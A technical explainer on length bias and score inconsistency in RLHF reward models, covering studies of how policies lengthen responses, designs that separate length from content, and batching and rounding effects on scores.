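Balancing nearly eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three data sets. Some of this loss was to be expected because the test pairs were still unbalanced, so a model that no longer favored longer responses got fewer of them right. Balancing also shrinks the training data, by about a quarter or more on RLCD. Still, the balanced WebGPT model was barely better than guessing, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length.

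On Stack, the less accurate reward model produced the better policy. The judges preferred this policy's responses to those from ordinary training, even though they were shorter than the starting policy's, which averaged 203 tokens. If the judges favored length, that bias would have worked against this policy, so the result is stronger than most of the others. It also shows that a loss of accuracy on unbalanced test pairs can be misleading.

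Balancing hardly changed the correlation on RLCD, which is harder to explain. Balancing ensures that length by itself no longer predicts which response won, but features that go with length still can. Suppose helpful responses contain more suggestions than unhelpful ones of the same length. A reward model trained on the balanced data could learn to reward suggestions. It would then tend to score longer responses higher because they usually contain more suggestions, even if it ignored length itself. This may have happened on RLCD, but the experiment didn't test it.

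The researchers also tried adding pairs in which the rejected response had been written for a different prompt. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, but the policies still wrote longer responses than before training. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger drift penalty or an explicit length penalty, did not prevent responses from getting longer either. In some runs, these changes stopped the policy from improving its scores at all.

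### Does policy training still make responses longer?

A policy can exaggerate a slight preference in the data. In the Reddit summary data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning doubled the length of the policy's summaries, even when the reward was the average score of five reward models, because all five favored longer summaries. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

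*Cliff* (2026) explains the mechanism for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a newer algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the spread of rewards in the group, and applies the result, called the advantage, to every token in the response. Almost every token continues the response instead of ending it, so the pressure toward longer responses is

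sum over the group of (advantage × length)

Suppose three responses have 100, 200 and 300 tokens and advantages of −0.5, −0.5 and 1. Multiplying each length by its advantage and adding the results gives −50 − 100 + 300 = 150, so the update favors longer responses. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this sum is positive only if the correct answers are longer on average. The paper concludes that a policy can't exploit length under such a reward, because the update favors longer responses only when they are more often correct.

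With a reward model, the same sum is positive whenever longer responses to a prompt tend to score higher, whether or not they are better. The correlation within prompts therefore predicts whether GRPO will make responses longer or shorter, but it doesn't reliably predict by how much. PPO provides some evidence of this. Of the three reward models Shen and colleagues tested, the one with a correlation of 0.39 made responses 2 percent longer, while the one with 0.18 made them 34 percent longer. The drift penalty also has a large effect on length. Without it, summaries of Reddit posts averaged 220 tokens instead of 51, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58 percent of the time.

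Recent reward models have not ended the problem. Skywork trained its reward models to have no length bias, as *One Bias After Another* notes. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, nevertheless saw large increases when they trained two Qwen3 policies with GRPO against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters:

| Policy and benchmark | Average length | Benchmark score |
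|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 1,171 → 2,343 tokens | 77.2 → 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 → 1,670 | 50.2 → 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 1,139 → 2,374 | 66.6 → 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 → 1,993 | 40.1 → 33.9 |

The smaller policy improved on only one of the two benchmarks. The larger policy did better on both, but the extra length wasn't necessary. When the researchers scaled down the rewards of long responses, the larger policy scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with an average of 1,178 tokens.

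Discouraging length does not always work so well. Lamparth and colleagues trained a different policy, Llama-3.2-3B, with the same algorithm and reward model. When they penalized every token, the responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed too much confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Without the penalty, training left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. The two experiments differed in their policies, prompts and training settings as well as in how they discouraged length, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

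How developers use reward scores also affects response length. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also lengthened responses in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used scores from ArmoRM, a reward model trained to counteract length bias. Policies trained directly on the scores showed much less length bias than those trained with DPO or a related method, for which the researchers first converted the scores into preference pairs. They suggest this conversion may bring the bias back.

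Recording only which response won can create a preference for length even when the scores don't favor length on average. Suppose longer responses win 60 of 100 comparisons by 1 point each and lose the other 40 by 1.5 points each. Their average advantage is zero, but the longer response is recorded as the chosen one in 60 percent of pairs.

Some developers monitor length while the policy is training, because the outcome depends on much besides the reward model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes reward models that favored longer outputs regardless of how good the reasoning was. Testing and correcting them before reinforcement learning often didn't stop the policy from exploiting this preference. The developers therefore tracked output length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy wrote more without solving more tasks or reasoning in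 greater depth.

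## Is it length itself that the reward model rewards?

A reward model that scores longer responses higher may be responding to their length, to the extra information in them, or to both. A correlation between length and score can't separate these, because longer responses to the same prompt usually contain more information. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* with a classifier that judges whether a movie review is positive, a task where length should hardly matter. They drew several samples of reviews, ranging from one where positive and negative reviews were equally likely to be long to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. As positive reviews became more likely to be long, the average score of long reviews rose further above that of short ones. The classifier never changed, so the apparent effect of length came from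 the choice of reviews.

To test whether a reward model rewards length itself, an engineer needs to compare its scores for responses that differ only in length. Collected responses rarely include such pairs, so the engineer has to create them.

### Four answers to the same question

The ideal test uses four answers to each question: a short correct one, a long correct one, a short incorrect one and a long incorrect one. Math problems suit this design because a program can check the result, and a solution can become longer without its result changing. Suppose a reward model gives the four kinds of answer these average scores:

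| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Incorrect | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Comparing scores along a row isolates the effect of length. Here, greater length adds 0.6 points to correct answers and 1.2 points to incorrect ones, a difference that the average of 0.9 would hide. Comparing down a column isolates the effect of correctness, which adds 1.5 points among short answers but only 0.9 among long ones.

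The diagonals compare responses that differ in both length and correctness. The short correct answer beats the long incorrect one by 0.3 points, a predicted probability of 57 percent. The long correct answer beats the short incorrect one by 2.1 points, or 89 percent. The first comparison is harder for a reward model that favors long responses, and the second is harder for one that favors short responses. An engineer who runs only one of them can miss a serious bias in the other direction.

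### Newer reward models can penalize long answers

*One Bias After Another* applies three of the four cells to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They asked the same language model to rewrite each correct solution with more explanation and context, making it at least two to three times as long but keeping the answer. The verbose versions averaged 477 words.

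Five reward models each scored all three solutions. The researchers measured accuracy as how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one, first using the concise correct version and then the verbose one. If verbosity doesn't affect which solution scores higher, the two accuracies are equal.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Gap |
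|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The OpenAssistant model, from 2023, is by far the oldest of the five. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, but it usually scored the correct one higher when it was also much longer. The model would have ranked first in a test where all the correct solutions were verbose.

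The four newer models made the opposite mistake. The Allen Institute's model was 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, so on at least a quarter of the problems it scored the correct solution above the wrong one only in the concise version. The paper attributes this to developers overcorrecting when they selected training data to remove a preference for long responses. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare reward models trained with and without this selection.

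Some dislike of padding is reasonable, since a person might well prefer a 171-word answer to a grade-school problem over a 477-word one. The paper doesn't require a reward model to score the two versions equally, but it does hold that verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer win, and all four newer models fall short of that standard.

Correlations between length and score would not have revealed the penalty. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation is between 0.27 and 0.47 for all four newer models. These figures mix different prompts, but the penalty also doesn't show up among 64 ordinary answers to the same math problem, where the correlations for these models are between −0.02 and 0.03. Either the penalty applies only to solutions much longer than a language model normally writes, or something else about the rewrites lowers their scores.

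The penalty on longer responses may also be specific to math. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correlations between length and reward within prompts were between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models and −0.06 for the Allen Institute's. A slight preference for longer responses would fit the results of Li and colleagues, whose policies wrote much longer responses when trained against a Skywork model. The same reward model can therefore penalize a padded math solution and still push a policy toward longer answers on other tasks.

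The design leaves out a verbose incorrect solution, so it can't show how often the OpenAssistant model would choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one, which is the error one would most expect from a model that rewards length. The omission also matters for the newer models. In the verbose test, only the correct solution is rewritten, and a language model with 8 billion parameters may introduce mistakes or clumsy explanations when it nearly triples the text. Rewriting the incorrect solution in the same way would expose both solutions to that risk. If accuracy then returned to its earlier level, the 25-point drop would come from rewriting only one solution and not from a failure to judge long ones.

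### Removing a verbosity direction

The same paper also tests a repair that needs no retraining. It changes the list of numbers that the scalar head receives for the final token, here called h. The researchers average h over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct solutions, subtract the second average from the first, and rescale the result so that its squares add up to 1. This gives a direction p, which describes how the network's representation of a verbose solution typically differs from that of a concise one. For every new response, they compute

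h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

and pass h_new to the scalar head. The product p · h, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far the response lies in the verbose direction. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1, the value used for length, nothing remains in that direction.

The operation can correct a preference for long or for short responses, and a little algebra shows why. If the scalar head multiplies h by the weights w, then at α = 1

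new score = w · h − (p · h) · (w · p)

The factor w · p is the number of points the head awards per unit of verbosity. Suppose it is 0.5, and p · h is 5 for a verbose solution and 1 for a concise one. The correction subtracts 2.5 points from the verbose solution's score and 0.5 from the concise one's. If the head penalizes verbosity, with w · p at −0.5, the same formula adds those points instead.

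| Reward model | Accuracy with verbose correct solution, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| Allen Institute | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |

The change in verbose accuracy is statistically significant for every model except the last. Accuracy with concise solutions changed by less than a point for the four newer models. The gap disappeared for the OpenAssistant model, but its accuracy ended up slightly below chance on both versions, so only length had been helping it on these problems.

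In most of the models, one direction captures much of the difference between verbose and concise solutions. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random verbose solution above a random concise one. They then removed the direction that best separated the two and trained a new classifier. For the Allen Institute's model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, close to guessing. For the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so some information about verbosity remained.

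But p, the direction that separates verbose from concise solutions, may include more than length, because the rewritten solutions could also be more formal, more repetitive or differently formatted. Closing the gap therefore shows that the reward models reacted to something the rewrites have in common, which may not be the number of words.

### When a rewrite changes more than the length

Language models asked to change one thing about a text usually change other things too. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make texts longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else", but it also removed stray HTML tags, tidied the formatting and made the tone more formal. If a reward model rewards tidiness, the rewrite will score higher whether it is longer or shorter.

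Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. For a response that was originally short, they ask for a longer version and then for a shorter version of that, and compare the two rewrites:

effect of length = score of the longer rewrite − score of its shorter rewrite

For an originally long response, they instead shorten it, lengthen the result, and subtract the first rewrite's score from the second's. They average these differences over all the responses. Each difference is between two GPT-4o rewrites, so the effect of GPT-4o's style should cancel.

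To see when it does cancel, write the score as f + g, where f depends on length and on the things a rewrite leaves alone, such as the topic, and g depends on the things it may alter, such as spelling. Comparing a short original with its longer rewrite gives

f(long) − f(short) + g(rewrite) − g(original)

and the last two terms don't cancel if GPT-4o has fixed the spelling. With two rewrites, the formula becomes

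f(long) − f(short) + g(first rewrite) − g(second rewrite)

If both rewrites alter the text in the same way on average, the last two terms cancel. The method therefore assumes that the score is the sum of its two parts and that GPT-4o's side effects are the same whether it lengthens or shortens the text. The second assumption is doubtful for length, because shortening can delete a useful example that a later request to lengthen the text won't necessarily restore.

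Reber and colleagues checked the method on a property that should have no effect, whether a movie review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. In one example, with typos in 30 percent of the words, the reward model FsfairX scored the review −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole data set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the other estimates moved further from zero as the typos increased.

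Comparing a longer answer with a second rewrite instead of the original can reverse the conclusion about length. For an answer explaining why people shake their limbs after stretching, the reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.113, a longer rewrite 0.127, and a shorter rewrite of that 0.138. Extra length therefore appears to raise the score when the longer version is compared with the original, but to lower it when compared with the shorter rewrite. Most likely, GPT-4o improved the writing when it rewrote the answer, and ArmoRM scored the improved text higher when it was short.

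The paper also lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from the same data. With single rewrites, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019 points. With double rewrites, it scores higher in five, and the average advantage is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the remaining effect of length, but they illustrate how much of an apparent length preference can come from the rewriting.

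Across the reward models they tested, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they used double rewrites than when they compared the average scores of long and short responses. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. They also found that a reward model from NCSOFT, designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, had improved less on length than the comparison of averages indicated, and may have begun to penalize complexity.

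Their conclusion is too broad for reward models in general. The simple comparison pools responses to different prompts, which is a weak baseline, and the models they tested all date from 2024. The conclusion also can't easily explain why a policy wrote twice as much after training. But the result is a good reason to distrust any test that compares an original with a rewrite, including the one on math problems. In that test, Llama solved the problems and rewrote the solutions, so the difference in style is probably smaller than with answers written by people. A stricter version would have Llama shorten the 477-word solutions again and use the results as the concise solutions.

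Double rewriting is cheap enough for routine use, since both rounds cost about $60 for 25,000 movie reviews. The engineer still has to read a sample of the rewrites, because GPT-4o sometimes answered a text phrased as a question instead of rewriting it.

### Changing length or content separately

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used one set of pairs to vary length and another to vary content. For the first, GPT-4o-mini brought a response to about the length of its competitor by adding or removing filler, repeating or cutting sentences, or paraphrasing, while keeping its meaning. For the second, it removed details or changed facts but kept the response in the same one of five length ranges. A separate classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

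They used the first set to look for reversals. Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a short response B. If B scores higher once A has been cut to B's length without losing any content, length probably decided the original comparison. The researchers repeated this with several shortened versions of A and lengthened versions of B, and classified the pair as length-biased if more than half of the comparisons reversed (at least six out of ten with five versions of each response).

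By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47 percent) were length-biased for a reference model with 3 billion parameters. One should not expect the same share in an ordinary data set, because Kim and colleagues selected only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. This selection also means that the test was not designed to detect a length penalty like that of the newer reward models.

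Some reversals may have nothing to do with length, because almost any edit can change the order of A and B when their scores are nearly equal. A useful control is to paraphrase A without changing its length and count the reversals again. If paraphrasing reversed 30 percent of comparisons and shortening reversed 50 percent, only the extra 20 percentage points would be evidence of length bias. Rewriting can also polish a response, which makes A less likely to lose after shortening and B more likely to win after lengthening, so these effects partly offset each other.

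Kim and colleagues then trained an existing reward model on about 412,000 of the new pairs. They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using only cases in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Accuracy rose from 25 percent to 49 percent, which is about chance, so the retrained model had lost the preference for length without learning what people liked about the shorter responses. A policy trained against the retrained model still wrote responses 45 percent shorter than one trained against the original, and it beat the same opponent slightly more often, 33 percent of the time instead of 28.

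### When length is a sign of quality

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts in its usual way, then concisely, then in detail. People preferred the concise answer to the usual one 11 percent of the time, and the detailed answer to the usual one 62 percent of the time. Ten reward models gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, so they put the three kinds of answer in the same order as people did. Hu and colleagues treat these scores as evidence of length bias, but a reward model without any length bias could produce the same order.

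Their split of quality into desirability and information mass helps explain why. Under this split, length matters mainly because it adds information. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much varied content the response adds given the prompt.

If this account is right, extra words without extra information shouldn't help. The researchers tested this by pasting three copies of GPT-4's answer in a row. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the single copy more often than not. Repetition is itself a flaw, so the test can't rule out a small preference for length, only one strong enough to outweigh the repetition.

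More information doesn't always help either. GPT-4 also wrote answers of different lengths, and the judge compared them with GPT-4's usual answers, which averaged 364 words. The longer answers won 63 percent of comparisons at an average of 541 words, 71 percent at 708 words and 67 percent at 913 words. Entropy was still rising slightly when the win rate began to fall. Entropy also counts irrelevant details, so it is only a rough measure of useful information.

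People's preferences weakened but didn't disappear when they compared answers of similar length. Against other answers in the same 200-word range, the detailed answers won 56 percent of the time instead of 62, and the concise answers won 30 percent instead of 11. Both win rates were about half as far from 50 percent as they were without matching. Differences in length within the 200-word ranges may account for some of the remaining preference, but length can't easily explain all of it.

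These experiments mostly concern people and AI judges, so they show that rewarding longer responses can be right, not that a particular reward model does it for the right reason. To find out, an engineer can score three versions of the same answer: a concise one, a padded one with the same information, and a detailed one as long as the padded one. The difference between detailed and concise then splits into two parts:

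detailed − concise = (detailed − padded) + (padded − concise)

The score difference between the detailed and padded versions, which are the same length, measures the effect of information, while the difference between the padded and concise versions, which contain the same information, measures the effect of length. If the concise version scores 1.0, the padded one 1.3 and the detailed one 2.1, information accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1-point difference and length for 0.3. The same language model should produce all three versions with the same number of rewrites, so that its style doesn't affect the result.

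The part due to length need not be zero in a good reward model, because people may dislike padding. The engineer can also ask people to choose between the concise and padded versions. If they usually choose the concise one, the 0.3 points in favor of padding have the wrong sign, and a small penalty would match their judgment better.

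## Why would a reward model give two scores to the same input?

A trained reward model is a fixed calculation, so it should always give identical tokens the same score. When it doesn't, the cause is usually a bug in the scoring code or numerical rounding, and neither reveals much about what the model has learned. People also say "the same input" when someone has reworded a text without changing its meaning, or when a second copy of the model, retrained on the same data, scores the same text. In these cases, a different score does reveal something about learning. If an answer loses two points when paraphrased, the model has probably learned to reward something about the wording. A difference between the two copies means that the training data didn't determine how to score the answer.

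### An accuracy that changed with the batch size

RewardBench also provides a program that measures a reward model's preference accuracy on any set of pairs. A user ran it three times with the same model and the same 985 pairs from UltraFeedback, changing only the batch size, which is the number of texts the model processes at once. The accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. The largest difference amounts to about 50 pairs.

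Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes several faults the developers found when they looked for the cause, most of them in the reward models and the open-source software that runs them. The most obvious one appeared when they gave a DeBERTa reward model a batch of five copies of one text. It scored them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first copy has a 68 percent chance of being preferred to the fourth. A reward model of another type gave all five copies −1.1133.

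Interconnects blames the DeBERTa software, which accepts batches without supporting them properly and gives no warning. Dropout left on by mistake could produce the same pattern, though. Dropout sets each number in a layer to zero with some probability, say 10 percent, and divides the others by 0.9 to keep the average the same. If the scalar head adds up 1,000 contributions of 0.05 or −0.05, dropout at this last step alone gives the score a standard deviation of

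√(1,000 · 0.05² · 0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The post shows only one run of the batch. A second run would distinguish dropout from a batching fault, because dropout produces five new scores each time, while a batching fault normally repeats the old ones.

Another fault was the loss of the end-of-sequence token, a marker after the last word of a response. Many reward models produce their score at this token. In one batch for a reward model built on Mistral, the software had cut two of five texts to the maximum length, which removed the marker along with the ending. One of Huang and colleagues' reward models gave a summary 0.65 at the marker, 0.24 at the question mark just before it and −1.83 at the word before that. Training adjusts only the value at the marker, so the others have no defined meaning. Losing two tokens could therefore lower this summary's score by about 2.5 points. In policy training,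 Huang and colleagues instead give every response without the marker a fixed score of −1.

The wrong chat template can also shift scores. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's turn and the response begin. A different template technically makes a different input, but the software adds the template automatically, so the user may never see it. For the model in the original complaint, the chosen responses averaged 3.61 with the right template and 2.68 with the wrong one. Accuracy differed by less than 2 points, so an engineer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the mistake.

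The developers turned off truncation in their program and moved the padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts in a batch to the same length, from after the text to before it. In their own runs with the wrong template, accuracy had been 43.1 percent at batch size 1 and 47.7 percent at batch size 5. After the changes, it was 46.6 and 46.7 percent.

Exact ties may explain the original jump, although Interconnects doesn't report how many there were. When truncation cuts off a long prompt before the response begins, both members of a pair become the same text. At a batch size of 1 they get the same score, and a program that requires the chosen response to score higher counts an error. In a larger batch, tiny rounding differences break the tie at random, which turns about half of these errors into successes. About 90 ties among the 985 pairs would be enough to produce the jump. The average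 margin hardly moved between the two runs (−0.0865 and −0.0867), which fits ties better than large errors in the scores. If ties were the cause, counting each one as half a success would have removed most of the jump.

Some variation remained after the changes:

| Reward model | Average margin | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model the developers consider strong | 2.64 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
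| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.82 | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| The model in the complaint, right template | −0.16 | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% |

According to Interconnects, most accuracies are likely to have errors of 1 to 3 percent, and models with larger margins may be less sensitive to them. The table doesn't support the link to margin size, since accuracy changed by about one point in all three models. A model with an average margin of 2.64 can still have many pairs with margins near zero, and small errors can reverse the ranking only in those pairs.

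These faults occur in particular versions of models and software. An update may have fixed some and introduced others, so engineers should test the version they use.

### Why rounding depends on the batch

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

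Each layer of a reward model computes thousands of such sums. To do this quickly, the graphics processor stacks the tokens of all the texts in a batch into one large table and divides the work into blocks. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) explains that a text's place in this table affects the order in which the processor adds up that text's partial sums. On a shared server, the batch also depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), calls this varying load the main reason that language model services give different outputs for the same request.

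The number format determines how much this matters. Developers often use the 16-bit format bf16 because it is faster and takes less memory than ordinary 32-bit numbers, but it has only two or three significant digits instead of about seven. Between 4 and 8, a bf16 score can only be a multiple of 1/32, so exact scores of 4.50 and 4.51 both round to 4.5.

Kasa and colleagues measured the effect on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. They trained 180 classifiers, kept the 158 that were clearly better than guessing, and changed how they ran each one without changing its weights or the text. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave exactly the same numbers in every configuration they checked. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons.

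With bf16, some labels did change, mostly where the two leading categories were almost tied. The label changed in 30.6 percent of cases when the gap between them was below 0.01, but in 0.18 percent when it was 0.25 or more. Scores could change even when labels did not. The largest change in probability, 57 percentage points, occurred in the group with the widest gaps, where no label changed.

These percentages don't carry over directly to reward models. The classifiers were small, and the ones whose scores changed most add up a value for every token, so their errors accumulate. A reward model normally takes its score from one position, as the BERT classifiers in the study did. In a comparison of 192 predictions, switching BERT from 32-bit numbers to bf16 changed its scores by at most 0.03 and changed no labels. Reward models have many more layers, so their scores may change more.

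### How padding can change the input

In some models, padding affects more than rounding. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and the longest response in its batch has 300. If the software puts 200 padding tokens in front of the shorter response, its first token moves from position 1 to position 201. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a separate list of numbers for each position and add it to the token there, so the moved response is a different input even if the model ignores the padding.

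Kasa and colleagues found that changing the amount of padding changed 20 percent of the labels from GPT-2 classifiers, which had padding in front, but none from BERT classifiers, which had padding at the end. Qwen3 also had padding in front, but none of its 29,463 labels changed, because it uses only the distances between tokens. When the leading category was at least 4 points ahead, padding still changed 363 of about 121,000 labels, while the rounding from switching to bf16 changed none.

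Numbering only the real tokens solves the problem, but the developer has to use the same numbering in training. When Kasa and colleagues switched to it only after training, accuracy fell by up to 9.9 points.

Most current reward models start from language models that, like Qwen3, use distances between tokens, so their scores should depend little on padding. A measurement by Huang and colleagues agrees with this. They trained their reward models with padding at the end, but during PPO they had to put it before the prompt so that the policy could continue from the last word. This changed the average score of their largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, by −0.000544. That is negligible, although larger shifts in the scores of individual responses could have cancelled out in the average.

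The other texts in a batch can also affect a score directly when developers compress a model to 8-bit integers. Some software sets the rounding step based on the largest numbers in the whole batch, so one text that produces unusually large numbers can make the rounding coarser for every text. Changing only the other texts in the batch altered 2.1 percent of the most sensitive classifier's labels at a batch size of 8 and 3.6 percent at 256. Fixing the rounding step in advance removed the effect.

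### How often noise reverses a comparison

Suppose each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the margin then has a standard deviation of 0.05 · √2 ≈ 0.071. If Φ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, then

probability of a reversal = Φ(−margin / 0.071)

| True margin | Probability that the noise reverses the order |
|---|---|
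| 0.05 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 1 | practically zero |

Many of these reversals don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 pairs the two scores differ by only 0.05, and that 60 of those pairs are in the right order and 40 in the wrong one. Noise reverses about 14 of the 60 and 10 of the 40, so the order changes in 24 pairs but accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Two runs should therefore be compared score by score.

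In best-of-N, swapping the order of two nearly tied responses usually does little harm. Small score changes matter more when selecting the best texts from a large collection. When Kasa and colleagues switched from 32-bit numbers to bf16, almost 13 percent of the texts in the top 1 percent by score were replaced. GRPO can also magnify noise because it divides by the spread of scores within a group. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by errors of about 0.05, this division turns the errors into advantages as large as those in a group with real differences in quality.

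An engineer can reduce the risk by rescoring close decisions under one fixed set of conditions. Kasa and colleagues tried this on 1,274 predictions from a bf16 classifier. They reran the 22 percent with the smallest gaps one text at a time in 32-bit precision and caught all 44 labels that had changed.

### Four runs that locate the fault

Before testing the scores, the engineer should print the tokens that the reward model receives and check that the chat template is right and the end-of-sequence token is present. The tests should use a few dozen responses of very different lengths, because truncation affects only the long ones.

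| Run | Expected result | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Score a response alone, twice | Exactly the same score | Dropout or another source of randomness |
| Score a batch of five copies | Five equal scores, apart from rounding | Dropout if a second run gives new values, faulty batching if it repeats them |
| Score the response next to a much longer one | The same score as alone, apart from rounding | The treatment of padding, or the position where the software reads the score |
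| Repeat the failed run with 32-bit numbers | A much smaller difference | If the difference stays large, a fault in the code instead of rounding |

If the long neighbor in the batch changes the score, the engineer can replace it with a different text of the same length. If the score changes again, the neighbor's content is probably affecting it through the 8-bit rounding step. If only the neighbor's length matters, the engineer can first check which token position the score is read from. Kasa and colleagues found that reading the score from a fixed position in the padded text, instead of locating the correct token, changed from 3 to all 64 of the labels they tested.

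Interconnects reports that avoiding 16-bit numbers reduced the variation in its scores but did not remove it. According to the last row of the table, this means rounding was only part of the problem.

Passing all four tests doesn't make a reward model good, because one that gives every response the same score would also pass. Kasa and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried to correct the positions in 15 classifiers. The correction almost eliminated the changes in labels, but five of the classifiers had begun to put every text in the same category.

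### Judges that write out their verdicts

A language model that writes out its verdict can also vary because it usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes. Two runs can therefore end in different verdicts even when nothing has malfunctioned. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, but rounding can still change which token that is, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. In a small test by Kasa and colleagues, GPT-2 continued three prompts at temperature zero in bf16, a 16-bit number format, once at a batch size of 1 and once at 32. The two continuations diverged within 14 tokens for every prompt, and by token 128 most tokens were different. With 32-bit numbers, the continuations were the same at both batch sizes.

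Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured how much current judges' scores vary on the same input. They had three models score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, repeating each input five times at temperature zero. Gemini-3-Flash gave each input the same score every time. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.4 to 0.8 points for Qwen3.5-Plus and 0.5 to 1.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, depending on the quality of the plan and the size of the group.

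The researchers also presented each plan in 55 other ways, for example by changing the order of the travelers or paraphrasing the text. Gemini had given identical inputs the same score every time, but its scores across these versions had standard deviations of up to 1.3 points, so they were highly sensitive to wording.

Zheng and colleagues calculate what such errors do to GRPO. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the average of its group, the chance that the update goes in the right direction is

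Φ(√S / √(1 − 1/G))

where G is the number of responses in the group and S is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the judge's errors. With eight responses and S = 1, the chance is 86 percent. Averaging four independent verdicts cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises S to 4 and the chance to 98 percent. But this works only for errors that change from run to run. Averaging four identical scores from Gemini would do nothing about its sensitivity to wording.

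### The same meaning in other words

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models keep their preferences when the text changes but the better response should stay the better one. They altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways and tried them on ten of the benchmark's top models from December 2024. Seven return scores and three are language models that pick a response. The table gives the accuracy of two of the scoring models before and after some of the changes:

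| Change | Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | InternLM2, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% |
| Typos with neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| Answer formats swapped in math pairs | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
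| "Bad" as a comment in the better code, "good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
| "Bad" as a comment in both | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% |

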